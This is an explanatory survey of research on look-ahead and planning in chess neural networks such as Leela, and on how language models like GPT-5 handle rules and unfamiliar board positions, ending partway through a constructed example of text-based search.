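If the information on h4 helps to choose a move to g6, it has to reach g6 through attention heads, which copy information between squares in this type of network. Leela has 360 attention heads, and each assigns a weight to each of the 4,096 pairs of sending and receiving squares.

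Attention head 12 in layer 12 affected the output far more than any other head. In 29.8% of the puzzles, its largest weight was the one that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's. When Jenner and colleagues set only that weight to zero, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had much less effect.

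Remarkably, just one of about 1.5 million attention weights can have a large effect, but it does so in only a minority of puzzles, so the network must often have other ways to find the move. The finding also depends on the type of puzzle. Where the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move, the other 4,095 weights in the same attention head together mattered more than this one.

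A further experiment affected many more puzzles. Some of Leela's heads follow the moves of a particular piece. In a rook head, for example, each square exchanges information mostly with squares a rook could reach from it. The researchers identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads. They suspected that the network uses these heads to work out what a piece would do after a later move, such as which squares a rook on h4 would attack.

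To test this, they blocked information leaving the third move's target square, but only in the attention heads for the piece that makes the third move. They left the connection to that piece's current square intact, so the network could still represent the move but not its consequences. They used only puzzles in which the line continues past the third move. The log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or information leaving a random square, made little difference.

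Finally, they trained a probe to read the third move from the activations. For each square y, it computes

```
score of y = (U × activations on y) · (V × activations on the first move's target) + c
```

U and V are tables of learned weights, and c is a learned constant. The square with the highest score is the probe's prediction for where the third move lands, and a similar formula then predicts the square the piece comes from. The probe was most accurate after layer 12, where it found the third move's target square in 92% of puzzles not used in training. Its accuracy was 15% on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe relied on information from the trained network.

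### Look-ahead or an elaborate pattern

The probe shows that the network contains information about a later move, and the other experiments show that it uses information on that move's square to choose the current move. This fits the definition of look-ahead given earlier.

A sceptic could reply that a knight sacrifice on g6 to open the h-file is a standard attacking idea, which Leela might store as a single pattern of a king on h8, a pawn on h7, a knight that can reach g6 and a rook that can reach the h-file. If so, it might well record on h4 that a rook can get there. The weak network's failure on these puzzles rules out only simple patterns, because the full network has about 280 times as many parameters and could store far more complex ones.

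A pattern that specifies which piece will land where two moves later, and what it will attack from there, contains a small amount of look-ahead. So the disagreement is about how general Leela's look-ahead is. Leela may have a procedure for following many kinds of lines, or it may have learned a very large number of short combinations. Jenner and colleagues cannot settle this because they don't have a precise description of the algorithm. They also followed only one line in each puzzle, so their results are evidence of look-ahead but not of search.

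### Longer lines and competing moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to longer lines in the same network. Replacing the activations on the fifth move's target square affected the choice of the first move in most types of five-move puzzle. A probe could also predict the seventh move's target square, but its accuracy was low and only somewhat better than on an untrained network, so the seventh move seems to be close to the limit of the network's look-ahead. These counts include both sides' moves, so seven moves means four by the player and three by the opponent.

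Cruz also sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square, and this made a large difference. Take any three consecutive moves in a line, by the player, the opponent and the player again:

| Where the three moves land | Effect of disrupting the last move's square |
|---|---|
| The opponent's move lands on the player's square, then the player moves elsewhere | strong |
| All three land on different squares | moderate |
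| The player's second move lands on the opponent's square | weak |

The sacrifice on g6 belongs in the top row. The same order seemed to hold whether the three moves came at the start of the line or later. The attention head that carries information from the third move to the first also appeared to carry it from the fifth. Another head in the same layer had a similar role in some longer lines, mainly those that don't end in checkmate.

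One head treats the third and fifth moves alike, which suggests that Leela has learned something more general than separate combinations, since memorisation alone would give no particular reason for this reuse. But a general procedure for following lines shouldn't depend so much on whether a capture happens on a particular square. The network may have a few reusable mechanisms, each suited to a common type of sequence. Cruz says he cannot definitively tell true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

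To look for evidence of search, he selected 609 puzzles with two good lines, where Leela gave each first move a probability of about one half. He then disrupted the square of the third move in one line. This often made the network more likely to choose the other line, as one would expect if the third move had counted in favor of the first move in its line.

The result goes beyond following a single line, but the comparison between lines may be very simple. The probabilities of all legal moves add up to 100%, so weakening one line automatically favours the other. The main head also carried information within each line separately, with no sign of exchange between them. Leela could be scoring two lines in parallel and playing the one with the higher score, which is search in a modest sense. A chess engine also compares the opponent's possible replies within each line, and the experiments don't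 show Leela doing this. Probes could read the opponent's moves from the activations, but disrupting the squares of those moves had no significant direct effect when the player's moves used different squares.

### Solutions that the final layers override

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that Leela solves, which leaves open what happens in the ones it gets wrong. To investigate this, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, tested what the same network would play if it stopped early. They switched off the contributions of all layers after a given point, then read the move probabilities as usual.

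These shortened networks played weak but recognisable chess. In a tournament between them, the rating rose from 993 after layer 5 to only 1082 after layer 10, then to 1670 after layer 13 and 2268 for the full network. The faster improvement in the last few layers starts at about the depth where information about the third move reaches the first move's square, though this could be a coincidence.

In many puzzles, the correct move was the top choice after one of the earlier layers but not in the final output. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles. They kept only puzzles in which the full network gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the preceding moves had been played. In 63.4% of the puzzles, the correct move was still the top choice after the last layer's attention heads and dropped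 from first place only in the final step of that layer.

The line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the puzzles with forgotten moves, and most of the correct first moves are checks or captures. In 68.3% of cases, the network plays a quiet move instead. About 2,000 of the puzzles are mates in two, the same length as the example with Ng6+.

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead experiments on these failures. The third move's target square and the single attention weight leading from it to the first move's square again had unusually large effects. A probe found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that Leela solved. The effects were somewhat smaller than in the solved puzzles, but the look-ahead was clearly still there, although its result didn't determine the move.

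They suspected a learned preference for safe play. To measure it, they took terms such as king safety from the hand-written evaluation function of an older Stockfish and calculated how each layer's choice of moves would change them:

```
preference for king safety = sum over legal moves of
    (probability of the move × change in king safety it causes)
```

The early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, while the late layers increasingly favoured protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats. The researchers then pushed the activations in the opposite direction. Their most effective change, at layer 13, reduced the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats and led it to solve 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

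This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the failures, since pushing in random directions helped much less. But the 71.7% probably overstates how many solutions the change uncovered. In a general collection of 10,000 puzzles, the same change also solved about a third of those that *no* layer had solved before, and it made the network fail 129 that it had been solving. A network that attacks more will find more sacrifices, and sacrifices usually work in puzzle collections.

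When the researchers ran the search used in training on the forgotten puzzles, it spent an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, so the training target did not directly cause the forgetting. The network would have learned to play the solutions if these positions had come up in training. Most likely they never did, and the network applied a habit that is sensible in ordinary positions to exceptional ones. The final layer still raises the network's rating by about 600 points.

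A network can therefore contain a look-ahead algorithm without playing the move it finds. When a language model misses a tactic, we can't conclude that it has no look-ahead, because a habit may have overridden the correct line. Balogh and Jelasity's chess models had a similar but more basic problem, since they sometimes made moves that were illegal even on the board represented in their activations.

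### Tracing a larger network

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) applied a broader method to BT4, a newer and stronger Leela network. They trained simpler stand-ins for the parts of each layer, without first guessing which squares would matter. Each stand-in reproduces its part's output by combining a small number of features, which people can often describe in chess terms, such as "squares defended by an enemy rook". The researchers then removed features one at a time and recorded the effects on later features and the final move to map the influences behind each move.

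One of their maps covers Ng6+ and Rh4#, the moves in Jenner and colleagues' example. A group of features for rook attacks is active on h4 while the network chooses Ng6+, and other features carry this information to g6. This is useful confirmation of the earlier result because it comes from a different network and a method that didn't assume h4 would be important.

In the researchers' most detailed example, BT4 prefers the wrong move. White can mate at once with Qxh7#, but the network gives this move a probability of 28.8% and the check fxg7+ 35.8%. The network still represents the main facts correctly. Features on h7 encode that White's bishop on d3 supports the queen there, and another feature encodes which squares Black's rook defends, which do not include h7. When the researchers edited the activations to represent the rook as defending h7, the probability of Qxh7# fell to 9.3%.

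The trouble comes from an apparently irrelevant white pawn on g2. Without the pawn, Qxh7# rises to 91.7%, and removing only the feature that detects the pawn has nearly the same effect (90.6%). Lin and colleagues conclude that the network gives too much weight to its own defences. This resembles the preference for safety in the smaller network, although it rests on one position, and such failures are rare. BT4 solves 99.6% of mates in one:

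| Mate in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 99.6% | 97.0% | 89.0% | 77.6% | 70.7% |

The papers count each player's moves separately, so a mate in five is nine moves long, two more than the limit Cruz found in the smaller network. BT4 may look further ahead, but it may also find many of these first moves without representing the whole line, since a strong check is often worth playing before a player has seen the mate.

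Lin and colleagues also compared the features behind each position's two most probable moves. On average, the two moves shared 7% of their 100 most influential features, and the overlap was under 2% when the network strongly preferred one of the moves. This fits Cruz's finding that Leela processes competing lines largely in parallel.

The maps are approximate. In places, the stand-ins leave up to 40% of the variation in the original layer's output unexplained. People wrote the descriptions of the features, and some descriptions fit only about 70% of the squares where the feature is active.

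### What carries over to models trained on move text

The Leela results show that a network of modest size can learn to look ahead within a single forward pass, without anyone programming it to. This removes one objection to the idea that a language model might do the same. It doesn't show that any language model does, and there are reasons to expect less look-ahead in a model trained on move text.

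A language model has to work out the board position before it can calculate moves, and Karvonen's probes suggested that this may leave a small model few layers for calculation. Leela receives the board position as input, but information about the third move's square still matters most only around layers 10 and 11 of 15, though layers in different networks aren't equivalent.

Leela also has a different training target from a language model trained on human games. Leela learns to match the results of a search, so look-ahead helps it directly. Look-ahead would help a model that predicts human moves when the players are strong and a combination is available, but familiar patterns are probably enough in most positions.

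Even a network that takes the board as input may process moves differently when it imitates weaker players. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) studied Maia-3, whose input is the board, square by square, and a player's rating. Litman switched off its attention heads one at a time at ratings from 700 to 2500. As the rating rose, the heads that mattered for finding a fork lay on average 0.5 to 0.9 layers deeper in the eight-layer network.

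The shift was no larger for mates in three than for mates in one, and it occurred even for blunders, so it isn't evidence of longer calculation. Text models also adjust to the apparent skill of the players, which suggests that experiments testing them for look-ahead should use game records that imply strong players.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an equivalent test on a language model trained on move text. *Mixture of Masters* (2026), which trains small models on PGN, relies on the Leela result when it discusses look-ahead. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) calls the findings from games "task-specific and horizon-bound", meaning that researchers chose in advance how many moves ahead to look.

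The test would be harder to run on a text model than on Leela. A text model has no separate activations for h4, so information about a future rook move would be mixed with information about the present board. Editing the internal board, as Karvonen did, would not show whether the model calculates or matches patterns. Researchers would have to read Rh4 from the activations before the model writes Ng6+, and then disrupt that information without changing the model's representation of the board.

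Decoding a later move from the network's activations would not by itself show look-ahead. A model trained to continue games might carry some information about likely future moves without using it to choose the present one, as Slatton's observations of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct suggested.

Language models can also hold information without using it when they write ordinary text. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read the coming rhyme of a couplet at the end of its first line in the larger models of three families, but changing the information at that point redirected the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B.

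The closest work on a board game, *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), studies language models that write out plans before they move in noughts and crosses. In one example, the model's plan is supposed to force a win, but it has the opponent reply on an occupied square. The model also gets the number of pieces and the contents of the rows wrong in the same passage, yet its move is the best available. The paper interprets this as a sign that the model relies on features of the prompt and does not search from an accurate board.

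## Familiar and unfamiliar positions, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5

Experiments like those on Leela require access to a network's activations, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't give outsiders for their leading models. Researchers can still vary how familiar a position is and see how a model's moves change. A rise in illegal moves is the most informative change, because the rules are the same in familiar and unfamiliar positions.

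Pleiss and colleagues applied this idea to five language models, using 500 positions of each of three types:

- Well-known positions come from the opening. Each one occurs at least 1,000 times in the Lichess Masters database, which holds more than 2.7 million games by players with FIDE ratings of 2200 or higher.
- For the next type, a program played ten random legal moves for each side from the normal starting position. None of the resulting positions is in the database, but most pieces are still on the board and many pawns are near their usual squares.
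- For the random boards, a program put the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. It rejected only boards that were formally invalid, already finished or in the database.

The models received each position as a FEN line and had one attempt to name the best move. They gave their move in two notations, then justified it in up to three sentences. Because the justification came after the move, writing it could not help a model choose. Pleiss and colleagues counted answers without a readable move as illegal and used Stockfish 17.1 to judge the rest.

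The answers from OpenAI's models were collected in September and October 2025, and those from Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released stronger models since, and as of October 2026 nobody appears to have repeated the test on them. The closest test is in *Game Arena* (2026), which has language models play full games against each other. Starting games from 20 popular openings instead of the normal position hardly changed the ranking of models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, but those openings are familiar too.

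### How often the models broke the rules

Over all 1,500 positions, GPT-3.5 gave an illegal answer 74.7% of the time, GPT-4o 41.5%, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning 33.8%. (This GPT-3.5 is the chat model, not gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.) These averages depend on the mix of positions, and a third of the positions were random boards that would hardly ever arise in a game. The rates for each type are more useful:

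| Model | Well-known | After random moves | Random boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning off | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |

(The rates for OpenAI's models refer to moves in coordinate notation and the other two rows to moves in standard notation, so small differences between companies mean little. The overall rates above also refer to standard notation.)

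Gemini 3 Flash gave one illegal answer in 500 well-known positions and 258 on the random boards. After random moves, its rate of illegal answers rose from 0.2% to 8.2%. This increase is smaller than the one on the random boards but easier to interpret, because positions reached by random moves are unfamiliar but still resemble normal ones in most other respects.

Claude's 72.0% rate of illegal answers is misleading. Pleiss and colleagues limited its answers to 1,024 tokens, and on 200 of the random boards Claude reasoned in ordinary text instead of following the required format and reached the limit. Nearly all of these answers counted as illegal. On the other 300 boards, the rate was 54.3%, but that isn't a fair estimate either, since Claude may have started reasoning on the boards it found hardest.

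### Kings in check

Besides being less familiar, the random boards are more likely to have the player to move in check. This is true of 54% of them, compared with 0.4% of the well-known positions and 3.4% of those after random moves. Check makes most otherwise legal moves illegal, so a model that doesn't account for it will usually break the rules even if it moves each piece correctly.

In one of Pleiss and colleagues' examples, White is in check but has a pawn on b7, one step from becoming a queen. GPT-3.5 promoted the pawn, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning captured on d4 with a knight. Both moves were illegal because they left White in check. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 got out of check by capturing on d6 with the knight, but this gives up the win because Black's queen can then check on f2 and White can no longer promote the pawn. White should have moved the king out of check.

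Depending on the model, 57% to 97% of illegal answers on random boards came from positions with the king in check. The share was highest for GPT-5 with moderate reasoning, where these positions produced about 59 of the 61 illegal answers in standard notation. When the king was not in check, it gave an illegal answer only 0.9% of the time. The models without reasoning gave illegal answers more often even when the king was not in check. GPT-4o's rate in those positions was 32.7% after random moves and 51.7% on random boards.

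Toshniwal and colleagues' small model also failed most often in check. Familiarity seems to matter too, because a check appears to be harder to handle on a strange board, though the evidence for this is thin. The positions after random moves include 17 with the king in check, and GPT-5 with moderate reasoning answered all of them legally. If its error rate there had been the 21.9% it had on random boards with a check, the chance of 17 legal answers would have been about 1.5%. However, the two groups may also differ in how many legal replies were available.

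Pleiss and colleagues regard the illegal moves as their strongest evidence, because checking whether a move is legal is a fixed procedure that requires no judgement. They argue that people should get slower on strange boards but not break the rules more often. They had no human players to compare with, so they cite an experiment by Eyal Reingold and Heather Sheridan, in which experts and novices looked for double checks on boards that showed the pieces either as the usual symbols or as letters. The letters slowed people down, but errors stayed below 1%. However, spotting a double check is much simpler than choosing a move, and those people had a board to look at. A fairer comparison would give people only the FEN line.

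### Does reasoning mainly amplify memorisation?

Moderate reasoning improved GPT-5's moves on every type of position. Its average loss fell to 11.7 centipawns on well-known positions and 298.8 on random boards. Pleiss and colleagues give these improvements as reductions of 77.24% and 64.69%, from which the starting values follow:

```
well-known positions: 11.72 / (1 − 0.7724) ≈ 51
random boards:       298.81 / (1 − 0.6469) ≈ 846
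```

The overall averages give the values for the remaining type.

| Positions | Minimal reasoning | Moderate reasoning | Relative gain | Absolute gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known | 51 | 12 | 77% | 40 |
| After random moves | 493 | 72 | 85% | 420 |
| Random boards | 846 | 299 | 65% | 547 |

Reasoning reduced the loss on random boards by almost 14 times as much as on well-known positions in absolute terms, but by somewhat less in relative terms, so the ratio between the two losses grew from about 16 to 25. Pleiss and colleagues prefer the relative figures because the model had far more room to improve on random boards. That is reasonable, but the largest relative gain was in the positions after random moves, none of which occurs in the database. If reasoning mainly helped the model recall stored moves, we would expect the largest gain in the well-known openings.

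The claim that reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation is based on another measure, the relative gain per 1,000 tokens of output. GPT-5 wrote about 3,400 tokens on a well-known position, 11,800 on one reached by random moves and 17,000 on a random board. Dividing the relative gains by these numbers gives 22.5%, 7.2% and 3.8% per 1,000 tokens.

This measure can't support the claim. A relative gain can't exceed 100%, so at 17,000 tokens per random board, the highest possible value is 5.9% per 1,000 tokens. Even if GPT-5 had found Stockfish's best move on every random board, it would have scored only about a quarter of its value for well-known positions. The measure falls whenever a model thinks longer about harder problems. In absolute terms, the gain is larger on random boards, at about 32 centipawns per 1,000 tokens, compared with about 12 on well-known positions.

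The smaller relative gain on random boards also depends on how the study scores illegal moves, each of which counts as a loss of 1,000. Pleiss and colleagues report losses for the legal moves alone, using the coordinate notation:

| Positions | Minimal reasoning | Moderate reasoning | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known | 26.3 | 9.3 | 65% |
| After random moves | 292.1 | 69.5 | 76% |
| Random boards | 537.2 | 185.8 | 65% |

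Here, reasoning helped equally on well-known positions and random boards. The comparison isn't exact because the model gave legal moves in more positions when it reasoned, and the added positions were probably harder. If so, the figures understate the gain more on random boards than on well-known positions, where nearly all the moves were legal with or without reasoning.

Memorisation in the narrow sense can't explain the gains on random boards, because there was nothing to recall. Reasoning cut illegal answers there from 65.0% to 12.4%, and this improvement must have come from applying the rules more carefully to the position. Reasoning may still work better when it can build on familiar patterns, and GPT-5's results with and without reasoning are compatible with this. To test this, researchers would have to examine the reasoning, for instance by counting how often the model considers replies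 or names a known opening. Pleiss and colleagues leave this for future work.

Without reasoning, the models show little sign of calculation on random boards. When GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 made legal moves on these boards, the moves were no better than ones chosen at random. The average loss fell by 9% from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and by another 6% from GPT-4o to GPT-5, compared with about 70% each time on well-known positions. Pleiss and colleagues interpret this as diminishing returns from new generations of models. But three models from one company are too few to establish a trend, and because every illegal move is scored 1,000, the average hides much of any improvement when most answers are illegal. Turning on reasoning in GPT-5 reduced the loss on random boards by far more than two generations of models had.

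### Unfamiliar or just difficult?

Familiarity doesn't explain all of the difference between the types of position. In a well-known opening, many moves are nearly as good as the best one, so a program that picks legal moves at random loses only about 100 centipawns per move. On a random board, queens and rooks may be open to immediate capture, and a single mistake can lose the game.

Leela's results give a rough idea of how much this matters. Pleiss and colleagues let it search for up to two seconds per position, and its average loss ranged from 3.9 centipawns, presumably on well-known positions, to 53.7, presumably on random boards. The ratio is almost 14, not far below the 16 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Leela learned from games against itself, so random boards are unfamiliar to its network too, but it also searches. Its absolute losses are far smaller than GPT-5's, so the difficulty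 of random boards doesn't explain why language models play so badly on them. But a large ratio is not in itself a sign of memorisation. Leela made no illegal moves, but only because it filters them out.

The study also used a single input format, FEN. A reader has to add up everything to the left of a piece in a FEN line to find its square. This is harder for language models because they group characters into tokens. A common string such as "pppppppp", a row of eight pawns, may be one token, while an unusual row may be split into fragments that the model has rarely seen together. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that this could account for some of the errors, but argue that depending on familiar strings is itself a failure to generalise. Even so, a model that misreads the board has a different problem from one that reads it correctly but doesn't know the rules.

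### A chess network that mostly keeps to the rules

A network trained only on chess did much better on unusual boards. Its design comes from *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, in which Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how strongly a network could play without search. They had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position from 10 million Lichess games. This produced 15.3 billion examples, each with a position, a move and Stockfish's estimate of the winning chances. They then trained transformers, the type of network language models use, to predict the estimate from the position and the move.

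During play, a program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the move with the best predicted chances. The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against people but only 2299 against other programs. It completely solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, while gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, reading game records, solved 66.5%.

Only 1.3% of the puzzle positions had appeared in training, so the network can't simply have memorised the answers. It may have learned patterns, some form of look-ahead or both, but Ruoss and colleagues did not examine its activations to find out. Their results also don't show whether the network knows the rules, because the program only gives it legal moves to evaluate.

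Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network of the same size without this help. It had to predict Stockfish's best move from the 1,968 moves that can ever occur in chess, with no filter for legality. They removed from the training data every position that can only arise when a pawn promotes, such as one with three white queens or with two bishops of the same side on squares of the same colour. They then tested the network on these unfamiliar positions, along with others that never occur in normal games.

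| Test positions | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions from games | 100% | 56.3% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with promoted pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Game positions with too many pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Boards with up to 15 white knights and 4 white rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network made only four illegal moves in 1,000 puzzle positions with promoted pieces. In all four, it moved a pinned piece, a kind of mistake that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct also made, but it avoided this in the other 338 puzzles where a piece was pinned. Even with a very large number of knights on the board, nine in ten of its moves were legal, though almost none were good. Mészáros and colleagues conclude that the network learned rules it can apply to new combinations of pieces.

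The Chess960 result is weaker than it looks, because the network mostly moved pawns. Chess960 shuffles the pieces on the back row but leaves the pawns on their usual squares, so every normal first pawn move is still legal. The network chose a pawn move in 851 of the 959 positions. In the other 108, it tried to move one of the shuffled pieces, and 34 of those moves, almost a third, were illegal. The 74 legal ones were all knight moves.

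The network's choice of pawn moves also looks like habit. It advanced the d-pawn or c-pawn two squares in 72% of the positions, while Stockfish did so in 28% and spread its choices over more pawns. The best pawn to advance depends a good deal on the pieces behind it, so a player who adapted to each arrangement would vary these moves more.

### Playing Chess960

Mészáros and colleagues also had the network play whole games against the five weakest levels of Stockfish, 100 against each. In normal chess, it scored 61% and finished between levels 2 and 3. In Chess960, it scored 36% and finished between levels 0 and 1, even though full-strength Stockfish had played the first ten moves for both sides, so the network never had to play the opening itself. Its moves were legal 99.4% of the time in Chess960, compared with 99.9% in normal chess. If errors are independent, its chance of making 40 legal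 moves in a row is 77% in Chess960 and 97% in normal chess. Stockfish plays both games by searching from the current position, so it depends much less on having seen similar positions.

Mészáros and colleagues' network had almost the same Lichess rating in normal chess with very short time limits (1550) as in Chess960 (1571). They suggest that people also rely on familiar patterns and so lose as much from the shuffled start as the network does. This is plausible, but their figures can't establish it. Lichess rates each variant separately, and each rating is based on only 100 games. The network's opponents were human in 57% of its Chess960 games but only 14% of its normal games.

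The network did worst at Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. It finished last with a score of 15%, although 96% of its moves were legal. As in Chess960, much of its knowledge of how the pieces move transferred to the variant, but its ability to play well did not.

### How both results can be right

GPT-5 with minimal reasoning broke the rules on 65% of random boards, while a network with 270 million parameters did so on at most 10% of the unusual boards it was tested on. The studies differ in several ways that all favour the smaller network, so their results don't contradict each other.

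Mészáros and colleagues trained their model on 525 million chess positions and nothing else. The companies don't disclose how much chess is in their language models' training data, but it is a small part of a huge collection of text, and much of the chess data is probably game records. A model can learn to play well from game records without much practice reading an unusual FEN line.

The small network also has an easier input. A program first replaces each digit in the FEN line with that number of empty squares, so the same place in the input always stands for the same square. The network then picks a move from a fixed list. A language model has to work out the squares itself and then write a correctly formatted move as text.

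The two studies also used different kinds of unusual boards. In more than half of Pleiss and colleagues' random boards, the player to move is in check, and most of the illegal moves came from those boards. No starting position in Chess960 contains a check. On the boards with many knights, White is to move and Black has only a king, so White can't be in check either. Mészáros and colleagues' strangest boards therefore left out checks, which caused language models the most trouble. A direct comparison would run Mészáros and colleagues' network on the random boards, and Pleiss and colleagues propose a similar test for Ruoss and colleagues' networks.

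Until someone does this, the safest conclusion is that a transformer can learn rules that hold on many boards it has never seen. The transformer design therefore doesn't make the language models' failures unavoidable. They could come from the models' training, from misreading the FEN line, or both.

### Turning the board round

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) found good evidence that models misread positions. They asked six models to evaluate positions in centipawns, and then to evaluate changed versions that should have the same value. They had collected all the answers by 1 December 2025. Five of the models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered without reasoning. The sixth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoned by default.

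One change was to turn the board by 180 degrees, so that a piece on a1 moves to h8. The researchers used positions without pawns, because pawns can move in only one direction. A half-turn makes no difference to the other pieces, apart from castling, and the researchers kept only pairs of positions that Stockfish scored almost the same. A model passed if its two evaluations were within 300 centipawns of each other, a generous margin equal to about the value of a knight.

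All six models failed. The share of consistent pairs ranged from 1.6% for DeepSeek Chat to 10.6% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The models gave no evaluation for 1,367 of the 3,000 turned positions, compared with 355 of the originals, and in 1,324 cases they wrongly said that the position was illegal or impossible. The reason they gave most often, in 818 answers, was that one side had more than one king, although every board had exactly one king of each colour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, reported white kings on both d1 and e1.

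Before they could evaluate a position, these models misread which pieces were on the board. In 444 of the 500 turned positions, the white king stands on one of the two rows where Black's pieces normally start. A FEN line begins with those rows, so if a model relies on the usual pattern, it may report a black king there instead of the white one. Hu and colleagues suggest that the models have learned what FEN lines usually look like and read unusual ones badly.

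The results for mirrored boards fit this explanation. Swapping left and right also changes the square of nearly every piece, but it leaves White's pieces on White's side. GPT-5.1 was consistent on 73.2% of mirrored pairs and only 2.8% of turned ones. Some of this difference may come from the positions, since the mirrored ones still had pawns and the turned ones looked odd even in their original orientation.

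FEN itself doesn't seem to be the obstacle. Hu and colleagues also described positions from early in real games in ordinary English, listing the square of every piece. GPT-5.1's evaluations of the FEN line and the description agreed in 97.4% of cases, and even Grok's agreed in 54.2%. The obvious next step is to describe the turned positions in English too. If the extra kings still appeared, the models would have a problem with unusual boards in general, not just with reading unusual FEN lines.

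In another test, the researchers gave the models 500 impossible positions, such as boards with two white kings, and told them to reject anything illegal. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 96.0%, GPT-5.1 90.0% and DeepSeek Chat 44.2%. Models that mistakenly see extra kings on legal boards will also reject some impossible ones for the wrong reason, so a high rate may overstate how well a model knows the rules.

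### From the rules to judging a position

*ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) tests board reading separately from other skills. Its 3,500 questions fall into five categories, arranged roughly in the order people learn chess.

| Category | Questions | Typical task |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | 1,100 | List all legal moves, or give the position after a series of moves |
| Motifs | 600 | Find every pin or fork on the board |
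| Short Tactics | 900 | Find the first move of a puzzle |
| Position Judgment | 500 | Choose the engine's evaluation from five options |
| Semantic | 400 | Choose the comment that fits a move from four options |

The study tested 15 models, some both with and without reasoning. The scoring is strict, so a model that lists 29 of 30 legal moves gets no credit.

GPT-5 with reasoning was the best by a wide margin, with 79.3% of answers correct. Without reasoning, it got 44.0% correct. Across the six models that Wen and colleagues tested with and without reasoning, reasoning added 14.7 percentage points on average. Short Tactics was the hardest category, with an average score of 17.4%.

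With reasoning, GPT-5 answered 97% of the Structural questions correctly. These use positions from real games, so the result agrees with the finding of Pleiss and colleagues that the same model, with moderate reasoning, gave illegal answers in coordinate notation only on random boards. It scored only 40% in Position Judgment, where guessing would give 20%, although it wrote more in this category than in any other, almost 15,000 tokens per question. Knowing the rules and reasoning at length were evidently not enough to judge who stood better. However, nobody gave the questions to human players, and many club players might also struggle to tell an advantage of two pawns from one of four.

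Wen and colleagues also tested whether misreading the board holds models back, by adding a list of every piece and its square to the questions. The overall score of Claude 3.5 Haiku rose from 14.5% to 23.5%, and that of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 24.1% to 31.0%. The list contains only information that is already in the FEN line, so these models must have had trouble extracting it. Some of the gain may be trivial, because 100 of the 3,500 questions ask for exactly this list, but those questions could account for at most 2.9 points. The researchers tried this only on two weaker models, so it doesn't show how much GPT-5 would gain.

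GPT-5 still misread some boards when it reasoned. Wen and colleagues found wrong answers in which it referred to pieces that weren't on the board, contradicted itself about which moves were legal, or said a question had no answer when it did. In other cases, GPT-5 analysed the position correctly but gave a worse move than its analysis supported, which doesn't count as planning.

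## Reasoning models in full games, 2025 and 2026

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and other companies soon followed. Reasoning greatly improved GPT-5's moves in single positions. Full games are a harder test because the model has to choose well about 40 times in a row, and one blunder can undo all its earlier gains.

Reasoning models also offer a new kind of evidence of look-ahead, because they may write out candidate moves and the opponent's replies. In Leela, researchers had to decode look-ahead from the network's activations. However, a reasoning model's text may not show how it chose its move.

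### A search in plain text

In the version of Légal's trap that runs 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 d6 3. Bc4 Bg4 4. Nc3 Nc6, the immediate sacrifice fails. The table shows how a reasoning model might look for White's next move. This is a constructed example, not output from a real model.

| Step | Constructed reasoning | Check against the board |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The candidates are 5. Nxe5 and 5. h3. | Both are legal |
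| 2 | 5. Nxe5 Bxd1 6. Bxf7+ Ke7 7. Nd5 is mate. | Correct |
| 3 | 5. Nxe5 dxe5 6. Qxg4 leaves White a pawn up. | Correct |
| 4 | But after 5. Nxe5 Nxe5, Black's knight guards the bishop on g4. White has lost a knight for a pawn. Go back. | Correct |
| 5 | Try 5. h3. After 5...Bh5 6. Nxe5 Nxe5 7. Qxh5 Nxc4 8. Qb5+, White takes the knight on c4 and is a pawn up. | Correct |
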